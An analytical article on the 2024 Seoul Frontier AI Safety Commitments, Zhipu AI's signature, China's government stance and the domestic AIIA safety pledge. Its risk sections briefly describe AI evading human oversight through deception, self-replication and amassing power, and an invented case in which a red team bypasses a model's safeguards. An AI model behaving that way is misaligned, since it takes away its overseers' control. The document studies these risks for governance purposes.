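# Chinese AI Companies and the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

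## What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are eight voluntary promises by developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen developers signed. Nine were American, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and one, Zhipu AI, was Chinese. Four more companies have joined since, including MiniMax and 01.AI from China.

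The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework sets out which severe risks a company tests its models for, the threshold at which it acts, and what it then does. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not contain its risks. The British government presented this as a world first in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, because companies from the United States, China and the Middle East had agreed to the same text. A Chinese company accepted limits on dangerous models, but China's government joined none of the summit's agreements between states. It is an open question whether such company pledges can come before restraint agreed between governments.

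### Frontier AI and severe risks

The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the signatories defined as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. In practice this mostly means the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Because the definition is relative, a model at the frontier in May 2024 is well behind it two years later. A company whose best model trails the leaders could even argue that the commitments don't apply to it, though that argument would be strained coming from a company that signed as a frontier developer. Six months earlier, governments had used a broader definition in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). It also covered narrow systems with harmful capabilities, which might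 include a program that only designs molecules.

The text does not define a severe risk. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union came closest to a definition the next day, when they gave two examples, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A model might meaningfully help non-state actors make, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving and manipulating people or by replicating itself and adapting on its own. Cyberattacks are usually listed with these two risks. Governments had named cybersecurity as a special concern at Bletchley, and AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure are among the most common concerns in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a survey by a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models.

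The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents the hypothesis that few people who might want to build a biological weapon have the skill, and that a model that could stand in for an expert adviser would increase the number able to succeed. Loss of control can happen without a malicious user. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an event in which an AI evades its creators, acquires resources autonomously and replicates itself to amass power.

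The Seoul text has no figure for how bad the outcome must be. In its first safety policy, Anthropic had in mind thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Zhang and colleagues set the minimum for an AI catastrophe at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Two signatories could set their minimums that far apart and both comply.

### Where safety frameworks came from

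METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was the first major AI company to adopt it, and put its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy was loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous pathogens. Level 1 covered systems with no conceivable catastrophic use, such as a program that only plays chess. Anthropic placed its own models of the time at level 2 because they could offer some weapons-related information, but too unreliably to be useful. Level 3 would cover models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed low-level autonomous capabilities. Each higher level required stricter security and stricter conditions for release. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay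 release whenever its safety measures were inadequate for its models' capabilities. It did not define level 4 but promised to do so before training a level 3 model.

A week later METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general recipe. A good policy, on this account, covers five things:

- limits, meaning the test results that would make it unsafe to continue
- protections, meaning the security and safeguards that a given level of capability calls for
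- evaluation, meaning the procedure for catching early warning signs
- response, including readiness to pause
- accountability, so that outsiders can verify what the company does and criticise it

The Carnegie Endowment calls promises like these "if-then commitments". If a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if it needs time to implement them.

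Such a promise can appeal to people who disagree about how soon AI models will become dangerous, or whether they will at all. Those who expect dangerous models soon get a restriction that will take effect, while those who think the danger is remote or imaginary give up little beyond the cost of running tests. But the restriction is only as reliable as the tests that trigger it, and METR conceded that nobody could yet be sure of building tests that catch real warning signs without constant false alarms.

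METR also recognized that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones raced ahead, which could leave the world worse off. It therefore suggested an escape clause that might, in some scenarios, let a company continue scaling if it had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and openly declared that its own scaling was no longer safe. The Seoul text has no such clause and no provision that ties one company's restraint to another's, so a signatory that stops may have to stop alone. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

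Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks by the time of the Seoul summit, so the pledge largely restated their existing policies. The other thirteen companies, including Zhipu, would have to write something new.

### Bletchley, Seoul, Paris

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the government had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in a declaration that acknowledged AI's potential for catastrophic harm. The Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 produced the companies' commitments, a declaration by the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, and a statement by ministers from 27 countries, who aimed to have proposals for shared risk thresholds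 ready for discussion at the next summit. China attended the ministerial meetings but was not part of the agreements, MLex (2024) reported. The companies' frameworks were due at the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a marked shift there from safety towards adoption and investment. The summit's closing statement only noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier meetings. China supported the statement, but the United States and Britain declined to sign it, according to DW (2025).

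### The eight commitments

AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, holds a copy of the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The first five commitments cover risk management, the sixth covers accountability, and the last two cover transparency.

In Commitment I, companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models across the models' lifecycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what a model can do, where people will use it, and how well the safeguards work against foreseeable misuse. They should also consider, again as appropriate, the results of outside evaluations by independent testers or their home government. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, such as China for Zhipu and the United States for OpenAI.

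Under commitment II, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It then checks whether its models have crossed any of them and, if not, how close they are. It should define the thresholds with input from trusted actors, "including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate", and in line with international agreements that its home government has joined. It should also explain how it chose them and give specific examples of situations in which the risk would be intolerable. A threshold may be based on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model is used. According to the definitions at the end of the text, it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached a threshold, but the signatories did not specify who should be able to do so.

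Under Commitment III, a company explains how it will choose and apply mitigations, such as changes to the model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased model weights, to keep risk below the thresholds. Weights are the trained parameters of a model, and whoever holds a copy can run and modify it. The security measure covers only unreleased weights, but several signatories publish the weights of some of their models, which the text does not prohibit. The Carnegie Endowment points out that anyone with access to the weights may be able to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Since the companies also promised to consider foreseeable misuse, a developer that plans to publish weights should not rely much on refusals when it estimates the remaining risk.

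Under Commitment IV, the central commitment, a company sets out the process it will follow when a model's risks meet or exceed a threshold. It continues to develop or deploy the model only if it judges that the residual risk would stay below that threshold. If no mitigation can keep it there, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The company judges the risk itself, without confirmation from any outside authority.

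The other four commitments support these. Under V, a company keeps investing in its ability to carry out the first four and takes account of new science and international standards. Under VI, it assigns roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources internally. Under VII, it reports publicly on how it implements the first six, except where publication would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It should share what it withholds with trusted actors such as its home government, as appropriate. Under VIII, it explains how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing its risks, its framework and its adherence to it, so a company that involves none of them can comply by saying so.

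The signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices. They would have internal and external teams attack their models in search of severe and novel threats (red-teaming), work toward sharing information, and protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders. They would reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish the capabilities and limits of their models. They would also research societal risks and use frontier AI to address the world's greatest challenges. None of these practices had its own date, because the Paris summit deadline applied only to publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks.

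### An invented case

Suppose a company, Lark, has nearly finished training a model, Lark-4. Under the biology threshold in Lark's framework, a model's risk is intolerable if access to it raises the share of novices who complete a set of laboratory tasks by at least 20 percentage points. The tasks resemble hard steps in weapons work but use harmless material. The Carnegie Endowment describes such tests as approximations of an experiment that nobody could run, because it would end with the release of a weapon.

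For the risk assessment (commitment I), Lark recruits 200 people with no background in biology. All of them have search engines and textbooks, and half also have Lark-4, with its refusals switched off so that the trial measures the most help the model can give. Of the 100 people without Lark-4, 10 finish the tasks, compared with 38 of the 100 who have it. The 28-point difference puts Lark-4 over the threshold (commitment II).

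To mitigate the risk (commitment III), Lark trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter to detect them, and plans to offer Lark-4 only through its own servers. A red team finds a way around the safeguards within days. When another 100 novices use the red team's method, 32 finish. The remaining difference of 22 points is still too high, so under its own process (commitment IV) Lark does not release the model. It may improve the safeguards and run the trial again. Publishing the weights would increase the risk, since anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards and bring the difference back to about 28 points. If Lark also could not protect the weights from theft, a policy along METR's lines would require it to secure them as well as it can and stop developing further models with such capabilities until its security improved.

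Lark chose the 20-point threshold itself. If it had chosen 25, it could have released Lark-4 with the same 22-point result and still fully complied with commitment IV.

Real thresholds are seldom as exact as Lark's. Most companies describe theirs in words, and xAI and the coding company Magic stand out in METR's survey for their heavy use of quantitative benchmarks. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) lists researchers' criticisms of the early frameworks, starting with loose definitions. OpenAI, for instance, wrote of "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and reasonable observers could disagree about what that covers in a way they could not about Lark's numerical threshold.

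### What outsiders can check

Anyone can check online whether a company published a framework by the deadline, and whether it includes thresholds and a procedure for crossing them. METR's public tally, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories in December 2025. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The three companies whose frameworks lack capability thresholds did not necessarily break their commitments, because the Seoul text allows other kinds of thresholds. The missing conditions for halting are harder to excuse, given what the companies promised under commitment IV.

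Outsiders can only partly check whether a company has kept its commitments on released models. Researchers can test these models for dangerous capabilities, and if anyone can download a model's weights, they can test it however they like. But to show that the company broke a commitment, they would need a threshold precise enough to measure against, and the model would already be public.

Outsiders cannot test a model that a company never built. If a developer halts a training run because of its threshold and doesn't say so, outsiders cannot tell it from a developer that ran short of money or chips, or one that never came near the threshold. They also cannot tell a company that ran Lark's trial and measured 15 points from one that ran no trial. Public reporting under commitment VII could help, but each company decides what is too sensitive to publish, and may share what it withholds with its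 home government. The American government therefore might not learn what Zhipu found, or the Chinese government what OpenAI found, although the two governments would have to trust each other's companies for restraint to spread.

Nobody enforces the commitments. The text names no monitor, sets no penalties and has no procedure for removing a company from the list of signatories. Signatories may also let their approaches "evolve" if they explain the changes publicly. A company that found its own threshold too restrictive could raise it, publish its reasons and still technically comply.

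Supporters of the pledge knew most of this at the time. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed it in the UK government's announcement and added that regulation would have to accompany it. The Carnegie Endowment's case for if-then commitments also rests partly on the expectation of regulation. Companies can try out thresholds and tests faster than legislators can, and regulators can later adopt what works. If that is the purpose, some loose wording is tolerable for a few years, provided that companies run these trials and publish enough for others to learn from them.

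## May 2024: Zhipu signs as the only Chinese company

Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu AI in 2019, according to Asia Business Outlook. The company makes the GLM family of large language models, whose fourth generation, GLM-4, came out four months before the Seoul summit. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, ranks Zhipu third by market share among Chinese companies that provide language models to businesses. Its 2024 revenue was still small, at 312.4 million yuan (about $45 million), but DigiTimes reported that investors valued the company at more than 20 billion yuan by that September. That valuation is over 60 times the year's revenue.

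Zhipu's backers included four of China's largest technology companies, Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Xiaomi, according to *AI summit secures safety commitments from 16 cos* (2024), a Reuters report in The Financial Express. Alibaba and Tencent also build their own advanced models, but neither signed the Seoul commitments. DigiTimes lists two government-backed Beijing investors in Zhipu as well, Zhongguancun Science City Innovation Development and the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, but its list runs into 2025 and doesn't show which investors had already joined by May 2024.

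### The announcement

The UK government named Zhipu first when it introduced the new signatories. It described the sixteen signatories as the most significant AI companies in the world, with representation from "the world's two biggest AI powers". Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* pointed out that a Western-centric group of companies had made the promises around the Bletchley summit six months earlier to give governments deeper access to their models before release. Zhipu's signature therefore made a large difference to how the British government could present the new list.

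Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, contributed two sentences to the press release. He wrote that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-like abilities, could transform many aspects of life and brought a "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety". He said developers should therefore prioritize safety measures that align AI with human values and ethical standards. Zhang didn't mention thresholds, a safety framework or the promise to halt, and he didn't explain why Zhipu had signed when larger Chinese developers had not. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the American signatory Inflection AI, did say that his company looked forward to discussing its framework in France. But the statements from IBM and Meta were about as general as Zhang's, so his is weak evidence of how serious Zhipu was.

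The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the official list of participants, includes fourteen of the sixteen signatories but omits Zhipu and Inflection AI. Tencent is the only Chinese company on the list. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the list for Bletchley, includes Alibaba and Tencent but not Zhipu. The organisers thus had existing contacts with bigger Chinese developers, but the only Chinese company that signed was on neither list.

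### The companies that stayed out

Singer reports that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, after concluding that the project needed support from the world's second AI power. He doesn't name the companies or say how they responded. He writes only that their absence was "not necessarily due to lack of interest".

There is no good public evidence of why the other Chinese companies stayed out. A general refusal to work with American companies is unlikely. GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards* reported that in September 2024 Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu joined Microsoft, Google and Meta to develop security standards for large language models. However, that effort ran through an academy based in Geneva, and a company can help to write a security standard without promising to halt a dangerous model. The Chinese companies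 may have objected to making that promise, or to joining a pledge run by the British government.

They may also have had too little time, though this is speculation. If the organisers approached them only in the last weeks, a large company that had to consult many departments, and perhaps officials, could have missed the date without objecting to the text. Tencent took part in the summit without signing, but so did LG AI Research and SK Telecom, both from the host country, so Tencent's choice need not have a specifically Chinese explanation.

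### What China's government signed

The Chinese government had signed the non-binding Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes it as the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed.

Even then, Britain did not fully include China. The second day of the Bletchley summit was for "like-minded" participants, and Britain did not list China among them. China's Ministry of Science and Technology later said that Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui had attended that day's ministerial meeting anyway, but he was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph, according to The Japan Times (2023).

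Leaders at the Seoul summit adopted the Seoul Declaration by video on 21 May. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) gives the text and lists the signatories, which were the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity interrelated goals, supported the creation of AI safety institutes, and set out in an annex how those institutes might cooperate. They also mentioned protecting "democratic values" and took note of the companies' commitments.

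China could not have signed this declaration at the session, because the hosts had not invited it. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*, a South Korean presidential official said the hosts had discussed invitations mainly among those who attended the Bletchley summit. That reason is puzzling, since China did attend, unless the official meant the smaller group that met on the second day. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the think tank CSIS, gives some support to this interpretation, reporting that the hosts reused the Bletchley invitation list and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting. The missing signature therefore reflects the hosts' wishes and provides hardly any evidence of what Beijing would have accepted.

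The Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May is more revealing, because China attended this time but did not adopt it. In the statement, ministers planned shared risk thresholds and recognised that governments had a role in managing the risks of frontier models within their own jurisdictions and in promoting credible outside evaluations. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2024), in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation*, lists the Chinese government among the main participants in the ministers' sessions. Britain's participant list for the summit has twenty governments, and a comparison with the signatories shows that all of them except China adopted the statement. Eight more countries adopted it without being on the participant list.

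It is still unclear whether China refused to sign the ministerial statement. The British government said only that China had engaged in the discussions and that it looked forward to more. The newsletter Trivium China ran the headline *China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (2024). The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* states that Chinese representatives signed the statement, but the official list of signatories contradicts this. None of these accounts establishes whether the hosts offered China the text in time to negotiate, or whether Beijing objected to a particular passage.

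China refused more clearly in September 2024, at a summit on military AI that was also held in Seoul. It declined to join a non-binding declaration that humans should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Yet later that year President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that a human should make decisions on nuclear use. China was evidently able to accept a principle after declining a text that contained it in a different forum, and the same may be true of its conduct in May.

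### Did Beijing approve?

One interpretation of Zhipu's signature is that a company can make commitments its government will not. The most demanding idea in both the Seoul commitments and the Ministerial Statement is that somebody should set thresholds for severe risk in advance. Zhipu agreed on 21 May to set its own, and a day later the Chinese government stayed out of a joint effort to develop them. No other Chinese company signed with Zhipu. If Beijing had wanted to arrange a Chinese signature, Tencent would have been the obvious candidate, since it was at the summit and the British organisers already knew it. However, Beijing could have disowned a start-up more easily if the pledge became embarrassing.

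Officials may instead have known of the signature and tacitly consented. Singer writes that Chinese companies have more explicit connections with government than Western ones do, and that industry initiatives in China typically align with official priorities. Zhipu's connections look especially close. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says China's Zhipu AI gaining ground amid Beijing's global AI push*, OpenAI claimed in 2025 that Zhipu had received more than $1.4 billion in state investment. DigiTimes puts Zhipu's total funding at about $2.2 billion, so if both figures cover the same funding, nearly two thirds of it came from the state. But OpenAI competes with Zhipu and has an interest in presenting it as an arm of the Chinese government, and both figures date from well after the signing.

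What official reaction there was also fits tacit consent. Two days later, the state-owned China Daily mentioned Zhipu's signature without criticism in Yang (2024), *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting*. Zhipu did not lose favour afterwards either. In March 2025 it secured three rounds of state-backed funding within weeks, including 300 million yuan from the city of Chengdu, according to DealStreetAsia's *Ahead of IPO, Zhipu AI partners Alibaba Cloud for overseas expansion*. When the company listed in Hong Kong, Beijing's city government celebrated the listing as a milestone for the capital in *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026).

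But none of this shows that anyone gave Zhipu permission to sign. City governments invest in AI companies for economic reasons, and they don't conduct China's AI diplomacy. The ministries that do may have had no objection to a voluntary pledge with no monitor and no penalties, or may have paid it little attention. Evidence that Zhipu consulted a ministry before signing would largely settle the question, but none is public.

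The evidence supports only the conclusion that Beijing tolerated the signature, which is weaker than either reading. Beijing was willing to discuss AI risk, and had held its first high-level talks on AI with the United States earlier that month. So a Chinese company could sign an international safety pledge ahead of its government, at least when the pledge did not conflict with the government's interests. Zhipu's signature provides almost no evidence about whether a company could hold back a model that its government wanted released.

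### How observers received the pledge

The British press release contained only favourable comments, but several came with a condition. Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and called the pledge an important step towards an international governance regime, but said that regulation would also be needed. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the signatory xAI, said that the commitments helped lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation. On this view, governments would have to complete what the pledge began. For Zhipu, that would mean the Chinese government, which had joined neither of the Seoul texts.

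Chinese experts endorsed the pledge in the same release. Ya-Qin Zhang, a dean at Tsinghua, welcomed it as a step forward for public transparency about risk management. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, wanted action to follow and asked that thresholds be "interoperable", so that a company's safety measures would protect others as well as itself. This is a demanding request because each company chooses its own thresholds. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, said the commitments would hold developers accountable for their most powerful systems. Tse also addressed the ministers' session, according to Concordia AI.

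Others doubted that companies were the right place to start. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which had signed the day before, told reporters that he had asked everyone he met at the summit what safety meant to them and got a different answer each time. "You aren't going to arrive at consensus by the companies alone," he said in an AFP report in The Star, *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024), and he doubted that such a consensus would be the correct one. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the nonprofit AI auditor Humane Intelligence, objected that very few people and organisations build AI and collect the profits. A spokesperson for the Pacific Basin Economic Council in Hong Kong was more content, telling China Daily that voluntary commitments were "an interim solution" until governments agreed on cross-border regulation.

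Four major developers had agreed around the time of the Bletchley summit to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three had yet to provide access. This gave reason to worry about how companies would treat an interim solution. For its article *AI Seoul Summit*, Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry about the missing access, whether voluntary commitments were enough, and when the government would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

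## December 2024: seventeen Chinese companies sign a domestic pledge

On 24 December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, none of which had signed in Seoul. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the pledge was the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken. The companies promised to test their models, set up safety teams and be open about risks, much as the Seoul signatories had, but they did not promise to hold back a model whose risks they could not contain.

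### Who wrote it and who signed

The AIIA commitments take their short name from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which dates from 2017 and whose members include top Chinese technology firms and universities, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, drafted the pledge. It published the pledge through the alliance, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance in industry. The two bodies are closely linked, with Yu Xiaohui serving as both president of CAICT and secretary-general of the alliance, according to a CAICT announcement on the cybersecurity site Secrss (2025). The industry ministry also guides the alliance, according to Singer.

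Although the signatories call the pledge industry self-regulation, a state think tank wrote it. A Chinese company could probably ignore a British invitation without much consequence, but it may have found it harder to turn down a body attached to the ministry responsible for its industry. A signature on the AIIA commitments is therefore weaker evidence of a company's own intentions than a signature on the Seoul commitments.

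The companies signed under their legal names, some of which are hard to recognise. ByteDance appears as its cloud business, Volcano Engine, and MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu. In the English text, DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and 01.AI as "Zero One Everything". The other signatories were Zhipu, Huawei, Ant Group, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, 360 Security, China Mobile and the AI arm of China Telecom. The start-up Moonshot did not sign, though Singer mentions it alongside DeepSeek for a reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's o1.

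In December 2024 Zhipu was the only company to have signed both pledges. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments two months later, so all three Chinese signatories of the Seoul text have also signed the domestic one. The other fourteen companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, have signed only the domestic pledge. Alibaba and Tencent evidently had no objection to safety pledges as such, but their signatures don't show why they stayed out of Seoul, because the AIIA commitments have different organisers and different requirements.

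### The two texts side by side

Singer finds that the two pledges strongly resemble each other and share some identical language, and he believes the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text. He suggests that the Chinese text was written separately because ideas last better in Chinese policymaking if officials can trace them to Chinese roots. For the same reason, he says, China often launches a domestic project shortly before it moves towards an international one. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

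The table compares the Seoul text with the English version of the pledge from the China AI Industry Alliance (2024). Roman numerals refer to the numbered commitments in each.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external teams look for severe and novel threats (a best practice, outside the numbered commitments) | Specialists attack every model before its release or update (II) |
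| Focus of testing | Severe risks | Reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law (II) |
| Transparency | Public reporting on implementation, with exceptions for added risk and sensitive commercial information (VII) | Disclosure of safety measures and of each model's capabilities, limits and risks, with no stated exceptions (V) |
| Governance structures | Internal roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources (VI) | A designated safety leader and specialist teams (I) |
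| Data security | No specific clause | Defences against poisoned training data; encryption and access controls for operational data (III) |
| Infrastructure security | Protection of unreleased model weights (III) | Monitoring, regular penetration tests and a procedure for incidents (IV) |
| Open source | No specific clause | "Appropriate" safety measures for open-source projects (I) |
| Thresholds | The points at which severe risks become intolerable, with reasons and examples (II) | "Risk baselines" that each company defines (I) |
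| Promise not to deploy | No development or deployment if mitigations cannot keep risk below the threshold (IV) | None |
| Published framework | Due by the Paris summit in February 2025 | None |

The Chinese text is more demanding than the Seoul text on several points. Its signatories must red-team a model each time they update it, and they have no explicit exception for commercial secrets when they disclose their safety measures. The clauses on data and infrastructure cover ordinary security failures that the Seoul text mostly omits. The Chinese text also has a clause on open-source models, which the Seoul text does not cover. Singer notes that companies like DeepSeek compete best internationally in open-source models. However, the signatories did not define "appropriate", so a developer could publish a model's weights with hardly any safeguards and argue that it had complied.

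The pledges differ more in what companies test for. A company that follows commitment II will learn whether its model gives unreliable medical or legal advice, but it might not learn whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen, because the text doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks. Companies may test for these dangers anyway, but the pledge doesn't require them to.

Some descriptions of the pledge make it sound more rigorous than it is. Zhang and colleagues quote a promise of continuous testing that includes "alignment checks", but those words are not in the alliance's English text.

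### What a "risk baseline" requires

The closest match to a Seoul threshold is in commitment I. In the English text, companies "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines". The Chinese, 主动设定符合实际需求的安全风险基线, translates more literally as "set, on their own initiative, safety risk baselines that fit actual needs". This wording comes from the July 2025 edition. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that this edition left the first five commitments unchanged. The word 安全 covers both safety and security, so a baseline can concern hackers or the model's own behaviour. "Fit actual needs" also seems to give companies more discretion than "realistic" does, since a company is the best judge of its own needs.

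In computer security, a baseline is usually a minimum standard that a system must meet before it goes into service. CAICT uses the word this way in its 2026 report when it advises companies to set a safety baseline at the design stage and derive common entry criteria for models from it. But it also uses the word for something closer to a threshold when it describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as combining four risk levels with baseline requirements, under which OpenAI may deploy only models of medium risk or below. CAICT thus understands that a baseline can limit deployment, though it did not write such a limit into the pledge.

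Seoul's requirements for thresholds don't apply to the pledge's risk baselines. A baseline need not concern severe risks, and a company doesn't have to explain its choice. A company could define its baseline as a maximum rate of politically forbidden answers and comply fully with the pledge. Such a baseline is plausible given China's national safety standards for generative AI. Ten of the seventeen signatories had input into those standards, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). A set of sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standards tests whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power.

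Nothing in the AIIA commitments matches Seoul's commitment IV. Companies promise to outline how they will identify and mitigate risks, roughly as in Seoul's commitment III, but they don't promise a particular outcome. The Seoul text required Lark, the invented company, to hold back Lark-4. Under the AIIA text, Lark could record the red team's result, follow its mitigation procedure, warn users in the model's documentation and release Lark-4 the same day.

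### Why there are no red lines

Singer suggests that China's growth policy may explain the omission. The government wants AI to strengthen the economy, and red lines could look too restrictive while it is trying to show that it won't overregulate. Memories of the crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic make that reassurance more important. Singer doesn't cite anyone involved in the drafting.

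CAICT's own writing supports him. The pledge's opening statement commits the companies to using high-level safety to support "high-quality development", a standard phrase in Chinese economic policy. In its 2026 report, CAICT approvingly describes a worldwide shift in focus from broad risks to the specific ones that keep industry from adopting AI. If safety work is mainly meant to help companies deploy AI, a promise not to deploy it fits poorly with that purpose.

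The difference is unlikely to be due to ignorance of the alternative. According to Concordia AI, when CAICT asked the signatories to report on their implementation, it referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Yet CAICT's 2026 report, in summarising the Seoul commitments, mentions responsible development and a promise to complete specified tests before release but leaves out the thresholds and the promise to halt, which are the main differences between the Seoul text and CAICT's own.

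There are at least two other possible reasons. First, CAICT says in the same report that the probability of events such as the use of AI in biological or chemical weapons is difficult to calculate. A drafter who believed this might avoid thresholds that depend on such estimates, although Seoul allowed thresholds based on capabilities instead. Second, a pledge meant for telecom operators and security firms as well as model developers needs clauses that all of them can apply, and few of them were likely to build a model that could help someone make a weapon. Growth policy still seems the best single explanation because it also accounts for how CAICT retells the Seoul text, but all three explanations could be true.

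### Do Chinese pledges turn into rules?

Even without red lines, Singer thinks the pledge could matter because the alliance's work has preceded regulation before. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials made recommendations and created a joint pledge on industry self-discipline. He writes that these recommendations formed the foundation for China's rules on deepfakes and on recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see online. If the AIIA commitments follow the same path, the voluntary promises would become legal requirements.

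The alliance released its draft pledge on 31 May 2019, before the rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and those on deepfakes in January 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued both sets of rules jointly with other agencies, including the industry ministry, which is CAICT's parent. CAICT's recommendations could therefore plausibly have influenced the final text.

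The 2019 draft's content is less convincing as a source of law. New America called it "relatively general" and drew attention to the phrase "secure/safe and controllable". In the opening lines of DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), the drafters called AI a driving force for a new technological revolution and hoped for a "fair and orderly development environment". Language this broad is compatible with almost any later rule. The working groups' recommendations may have been more specific, and Singer gives them most of the credit. But he names only two successes and doesn't say how many of the alliance's documents led to nothing, so the precedent shows that an AIIA pledge can come before regulation but not how often this happens.

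Influence may also run through the companies themselves. Zhang and colleagues date the national standard for generative AI services to April 2025, only four months after the AIIA commitments, so work on it had presumably begun before the pledge. If so, the same companies were helping to shape the standard and signing the pledge at about the same time, and neither needs to have caused the other.

Some newer evidence supports Singer. CAICT reports that it has started work on an industry standard for managing the risks of AI systems, with requirements for organisation, procedures and risk control, which are also the subjects of commitment I. CAICT doesn't present the standard as a product of the pledge, but the overlap is clear. The overlap also shows the limits of the precedent. A rule based on the AIIA commitments would probably make safety teams and risk procedures compulsory, and perhaps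 red-teaming too. It would not contain a threshold for severe risk or a duty to withhold a model unless somebody added them.

### The July 2025 revision

CAICT and its partners released a revised version, the *China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework*, on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. They released it at a session on development and safety hosted by the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which had launched at the Paris summit that February. CnAISDA presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its eight founding members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, but no commercial AI developers.

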